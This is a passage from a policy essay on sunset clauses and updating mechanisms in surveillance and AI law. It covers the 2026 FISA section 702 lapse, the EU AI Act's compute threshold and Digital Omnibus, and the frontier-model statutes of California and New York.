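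According to Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified*, the proposed amendment to set that limit defined the permitted provider by reference to a secret court opinion, so the public still could not have known whom the law covered. In January 2026, Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center told Congress that the government could still compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies. Members introduced bills that year to narrow or repeal the definition.

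The expiry date brought a quick update, which ECPA's rule for old email has never had. But it also let supporters attach broad wording to a bill that had to pass and postpone a more careful version. Paul Ohm's objection to technology-neutral surveillance powers applies here, because little besides a promise and a list of exemptions prevents the wording from being applied to future services. The committee had a real reason to be vague, since naming the service would have told foreign targets which one to avoid. But that reason justifies secrecy about the company better than it justifies a definition that also covers the company's landlord.

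### Stopgaps and lapses

Congress passed 19 stopgaps across the 20 expiry dates. A few gave negotiators time to finish a deal. Others only postponed the dispute, as in the section 702 renewal of 2026.

The power was due to expire on April 20. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the House rejected both a five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded, and that Congress then extended the law to April 30. CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reports that the administration wanted the 18-month renewal without reforms, which members of both parties opposed. On April 30 Congress extended the law by another six weeks. The House vote was 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

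The extra time did not produce a deal. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined Democrats on June 5 to block a longer renewal from reaching the Senate floor. The House rejected another short extension on June 11 and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Some of the reasons had little to do with surveillance law. Sledge (2026) writes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to temporarily lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. Three days after the lapse, Trump said he would not support renewal unless Congress also passed an unrelated voting bill (Viviani, *Trump won't back FISA renewal unless Save America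 Act passed too*, 2026).

The lapse did not stop the surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under the 2008 act, orders already in force continue until they expire. The court reportedly approved a year of collection in March 2026, so agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. This prevents sudden harm but also weakens the deadline, because a member who voted no in June could be fairly sure that no intelligence would be lost that week.

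Commentators have suggested that some companies might resist demands made before the lapse, or fear customer lawsuits if the law's protection from liability has gone. The same analysis finds little basis for either worry, because the transition clause preserves both the demands and the protection. There is also a precedent from 2008. After the Protect America Act expired, a company contested a demand made under it, and the surveillance court held that the demand still bound the company.

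After March 2027, without section 702, the government generally has to show the court probable cause for each target. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* gives the number of targets as 350,000, far more than the court could handle one at a time. Before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Presidents used emergency orders in much the same way to keep the export rules in force, though an order authorizing surveillance inside the United States would face a far harder constitutional challenge.

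The lapse in auction authority did more immediate damage. It began on March 9, 2023, during a dispute over airwaves that the military uses, and lasted almost 28 months. T-Mobile had already bid about $304 million for more than 7,000 licenses in a 2022 auction, but the FCC concluded that it could no longer issue them. In December 2023, Congress passed a separate law allowing the agency to issue them. Congress restored full authority until 2034 in a July 2025 budget law, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate and so avoided the filibuster. That fits the gridlock explanation for the long delay.

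The business-records power differs from the other cases because its expiry may have been the right result. The House and Senate each passed a version of a renewal bill in 2020 but never agreed on one. The power reverted to its narrower form from before the PATRIOT Act, except in investigations that had already begun. By then the phone-records program that Congress had built on it in 2015 looked like a failure. The NSA had shut the program down in 2019, and in February 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had cost about $100 million and had given the FBI new information only twice. Congress has not restored the broader power in more than six years, either because the FBI can manage without it or because its supporters lack the votes.

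### Whether there would be a debate without a date

Supporters of expiry dates respond that without a date there would have been no debate. The history of Section 702 supports them. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) finds that debate over the law tends to intensify as each date approaches, and that Congress has generally amended it through renewals. The House Intelligence Committee's Democrats count more than 50 reforms in the 2024 act. Several wrote into law safeguards that the FBI had already adopted, so the act does not fully explain the fall in FBI searches for Americans' data, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025 by the FBI's own count.

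Congress sometimes changes technology law without an expiry date to force it. It passed Section 230 and the CLOUD Act soon after the court rulings that prompted them, when existing law was hurting companies or agencies with influence in Congress. An expiry date matters most when the powerful party is content with the law as it stands. The intelligence agencies would have had no reason to accept limits on section 702 if the power had been permanent. In November 2026 Senator Wyden, who has long sought a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, told The Intercept that he had never felt so close to real reform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, responded to section 702's lapse with a post titled *Victory! 702 has Expired!*.

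Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters of renewal hope to put an extension into the annual defense bill before January, when a new Congress arrives with a Democratic majority that would be likely to reform the program. The power was still lapsed in early December. If the plan works, the renewal will pass as most of ECPA's amendments did, inside a much larger bill, with little of the review that the expiry date was supposed to force.

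Adler and Walker (2023), the law professors who object to agencies' use of decades-old powers, want Congress to revive regular renewal for regulatory statutes, though they accept that in some fields the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. A different Adler, the political scientist Scott Adler, worries that Congress has made its expiry dates too easy to ignore. He argues in LegBranch's *Reinvigorating congressional reauthorizations* that Congress has weakened its members' expertise by funding programs after their authorization has run out. He would limit how long such a program can continue before it has to shut down.

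A harder deadline suits laws that give the government power much better than laws that protect people. The government has to explain why it needs an expired power back, but when a protection expires, the people it protected have to find the votes to renew it, and its opponents only have to wait. If Congress had put a ten-year limit on all of section 2703 in 1986, the government would have had to ask again for its subpoena power over old email in 1996, but the warrant requirement for new email would also have come up for renewal.

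## The first AI statutes: how they provide for change

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has no expiry date, but the power to update parts of it is time-limited. The EU calls the act a regulation, but it corresponds to an American statute, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had to pass it. In the United States, Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI used in decisions about people, and California and New York passed laws in 2025 on the most powerful models. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act are still proposals.

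### What the EU can change without a new statute

The AI Act bans a few practices, sets safety and documentation duties for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications).

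The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this threshold by a delegated act, the closest EU equivalent to an American regulation. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to do so when necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission can also add benchmarks as further tests and put an individual model in the systemic-risk group even if the model is below the threshold.

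Article 7 gives the Commission similar power over the list of high-risk uses. It can add a use that falls within one of eight areas the legislature chose, such as employment or education, if the use is at least as dangerous as those already listed. It can also remove uses. But it cannot add a ninth area or ban any use, so either change needs a new statute.

Article 97 limits how the Commission uses these powers. After the Commission notifies the Parliament and the Council of a delegated act, they have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. If either objects, the act does not take effect. A new threshold would therefore normally take effect between three and six months after notification. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though delegated acts already in force remain valid.

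Most of these powers last five years from August 1, 2024. They then renew for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the term ends. Unlike an American sunset clause, Article 97 lets a power continue if the legislature does nothing.

Article 112 also requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of high-risk uses and the list of bans need changing. Broader evaluations of the act begin in 2028 and 2029 and recur every four years.

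### The threshold so far

The Commission has not moved quickly on the 10^25 threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member governments that September on plans to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

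LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarizes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still has the original threshold.

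Enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 people.

The delay has several plausible causes. Article 51 sets no date by which the Commission must decide whether a change is necessary. The unit with the relevant expertise is small and was preparing to enforce the existing rules. Companies had planned around 10^25, and a change just before enforcement would have disrupted those plans. Industry pressure may also be weaker than it was over computer exports. The largest AI developers would probably remain above any new threshold, so they have less to gain from raising it than computer makers had from a higher export limit.

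### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission left the number unchanged, but the legislature rewrote much of the rest of the act. The European Commission proposed its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on November 19, 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text on June 16, 2026, and the Council followed on June 29, according to Garrigues (2026). The European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have started.

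| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | Organizations must work to ensure a sufficient level | Organizations must support its development |
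| Bans | Eight practices | Two more: AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The act states its requirements in general terms, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked two European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one that August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Several member states were also late setting up the authorities that would supervise companies.

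The postponement has a lasting effect because the high-risk duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties take effect, unless the developer later makes significant changes to the design. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version indefinitely without meeting the new requirements. Each month of delay adds to the number of exempt products. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid significant redesigns, even ones that would make a product safer. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

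The Omnibus also changed the Commission's powers to update the act. It replaced the power to impose a template for monitoring products after sale with guidance and a voluntary template. It gave the Commission a new power to relax duties for AI in products where other safety laws protect people equally well, and required the Commission to use that power by August 2027. The Commission has no such deadline for updating the compute threshold.

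Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. This fits the postponed duties but not the new bans. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into nude images became widespread after the EU adopted the act, and the legislature responded within two years. It defined the bans by results, so they apply however a system works. A developer whose product could foreseeably make such images needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, tie adequacy to the state of the art, so the duty should grow stricter as filters improve.

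### What the American states did

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It applies to "frontier" models, which ZwillGen defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption but not under SB 53. The most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

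Those developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. Committee staff in the California Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Without specific standards, the law is unlikely to go out of date, since a company can change its methods without waiting for the legislature, but it also offers little protection against a company that chooses weak methods.

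Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting on January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the legislature removed that power before passing the bill. A California bill normally takes effect on the January 1 after the governor signs it, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would usually change the law no earlier than January 2028.

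New York rewrote its law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, having already agreed with legislators on changes. She objected that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one closer to California's law. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

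The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The cost condition would have become outdated quickly. If a billion billion operations cost one dollar, training a model with just over 10^26 operations costs just over $100 million. Once the price halves, the same training costs about $50 million, and the law no longer covers an equally capable model. The amendment replaced this condition with California's revenue test.

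New York delegated more power than California did. An office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules. It can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, and must withdraw its acceptance if that stops being true. But the act's definitions set the threshold. The office must report yearly from 2028 and include any recommended updates to the act, which suggests that legislators expect to change the threshold themselves.

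New York also requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to comply with them. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Colorado also changed its law before it took effect. The 2024 act requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and lets the attorney general write rules to implement it. In August 2025 legislators postponed its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

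### Flexibility or poor first drafting

All these amendments came within about two years of the original statutes, far quicker than anything Congress has done about the 180-day rule for email. But most of them did not update a provision that technology had made outdated.

The EU's dates moved because officials and standards bodies were late, a failure of planning. The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a "safety component" because the original did not make clear which systems were high-risk. Hochul's complaint about the RAISE Act was also about clarity. These repairs were worth making, but they show that legislators had passed unfinished texts. The two new EU bans are the clearest case of a legislature responding to a new use of the technology.

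The 10^25 threshold is the number in the EU act most exposed to technical progress, and the legislature gave the Commission a quick way to change it. Yet the Commission left the threshold unchanged for at least two years, while the legislature passed an amending statute less than eight months after the Commission proposed it.

The August 2026 start date probably explains the difference. Like an expiry date, it meant that doing nothing would have had immediate consequences, in this case for thousands of companies, whereas an outdated threshold sets no deadline for legislators to act. The start date also gave businesses a reason to lobby for delay.

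A law is also easier to amend before it takes effect, when few companies have spent money on complying and nobody has yet relied on its protection. The Department of Health and Human Services took advantage of this in 2002, when it dropped HIPAA's consent requirement eight months before organizations had to comply. The quick changes to AI statutes are therefore weak evidence of whether legislatures will still be willing to amend them in ten years. Most of the early changes also postponed or narrowed duties, which suits the companies that have to comply.

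### Training compute as a trigger

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which developers have extra duties. A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. Regulators can check the estimate against records of computer use, and small companies can tell at once that the rules do not apply to them.

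The scale is also large enough to leave out most developers. The export limit of November 2026 is 12,000,000 TPP, the measure of chip performance in American export rules. A data center at that limit can perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, it would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data.

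But compute is useful only as a sign of what a model can do. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the Act's stated reasoning, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Progress makes compute a weaker predictor in two opposite ways.

Cheaper chips let more developers train models above the compute threshold, so the law begins to cover ordinary models. France and Germany want to fix this by raising the threshold. Better training methods have the opposite effect, since they let developers build equally capable models with less compute, and some dangerous models then fall below the threshold.

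Suppose that training a model able to help design a biological weapon takes 10^26 operations in 2026, and that better methods cut this by two thirds every year. By 2028 it takes about 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but far below California's. In 2029 it takes about 3.7 × 10^24 and falls below both. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 in 2028 to exempt ordinary models, it would also exempt this one a year earlier. No single threshold can exempt ordinary models and still cover this one, because the law would have to treat models with the same training compute differently.

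Changes in how developers train models also cause trouble, because older definitions could assume one large training run. Developers now do much of their work after that run, through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold in New York's act because the act counts both stages.

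The New York definition is less clear when two companies train the same model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases it publicly, and another adds 3 × 10^25. The finished model is above the 10^26 threshold, but each company used less than that. Because the act defines a "frontier developer" by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", the second company could argue that the first company's training does not count toward its total.

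Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, is even harder to count. The small model gains some of the larger one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. New York's definition does not mention distillation. Developers can also improve results by running a finished model longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute.

Legislators could instead define the covered models by tests of what they can do. Such tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but a developer can run them only after at least some training, and a test that only the strongest models pass this year may be easy for most models next year. Legislators would therefore do better to use compute as a first filter than as the whole definition.

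The EU act comes closest to this approach, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can also add benchmarks by delegated act, whereas officials took ten years to replace an outdated unit used to control computer exports. The state laws rely on compute and revenue, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because a well-funded new laboratory could train a very capable model before it sells much.

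### How similar devices performed before

Most of the ways these statutes can change have counterparts in the older American regimes.

| AI provision | Who can change it | How a similar device performed |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 | Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | The president's power over computer export limits kept them moving while exporters pushed for increases. |
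| Designation of single EU models | Commission | The Entity List let export officials act against named organizations, and grew to 1,644 names by 2020. |
| EU list of high-risk uses | Commission, within eight areas | HHS could rewrite HIPAA's duties, but needed Congress to make hospitals' contractors directly liable. |
| Commission's updating powers | Renew every five years by default | American powers that needed a vote to continue usually came back with changes, though some lapsed. |
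| EU technical standards | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | HHS adopted HIPAA's standard for attaching documents to insurance claims 27 years late. |
| Safeguards in the new EU bans | Adapt to the state of the art without amendment | HIPAA's flexible security standard aged well, but a court's narrow reading undid a large penalty under it. |
| California and New York thresholds | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Formal reviews prompted fewer than 1% of the revisions to the agency rules in *Dynamic Rulemaking*. |
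| New York's use of federal reporting rules | State office, by regulation | A 2021 law lets changes in federal security guidance count in HIPAA cases, but only once HHS is investigating. |

The comparison is imperfect for the state thresholds because the formal reviews in *Dynamic Rulemaking* concerned rules that the agencies could change themselves. California's department can only send recommendations to the legislature, which would have to vote to adopt them.

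### The case against wide delegation

Whoever can change a threshold can decide who has to obey the law. Critics of delegation think legislators should make that choice in public and answer for it. The EU's safeguard is weaker than it looks, since the Commission's change stands unless the Parliament objects by a majority of all its members or the Council objects by a large majority of governments. California's legislature kept the decision for itself, which gives voters someone to hold responsible but makes yearly updates unlikely.

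Delegation can also make lobbying less visible. Few voters will follow a dispute over whether a threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26, but every company with a model between the two will. France and Germany argued for a higher threshold partly to help domestic companies, a concern about industry rather than risk. Legislatures are open to the same pressure, as the repeated postponements show. A useful precaution would be to require the Commission to publish its evidence about which models a new threshold would no longer cover and what those models can do.

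Courts set limits too. EU treaties allow the legislature to delegate only "non-essential" elements of a law. An adjustment to the 10^25 threshold probably qualifies, because the legislature asked for such adjustments, but the EU's Court of Justice might reject a threshold so high that hardly any model exceeded it. In the United States, after *Loper Bright*, courts would not defer to a federal AI agency's reading of the law. That decision does not bind New York's courts when they interpret New York's statutes, so they may give the state's new office more or less room.

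The FCC's reversals on broadband show the risk of instability, since each new majority could undo the last one's decision. The EU is less exposed because the European Commission does not pass between two rival parties every four or eight years, and a delegated act stays in force even if the legislature later revokes the power to adopt such acts. An American agency with power over a compute threshold would be more exposed. It could raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 by amending one line, which would exempt every developer whose models fall between the two, and the next administration could reverse the change just as easily.
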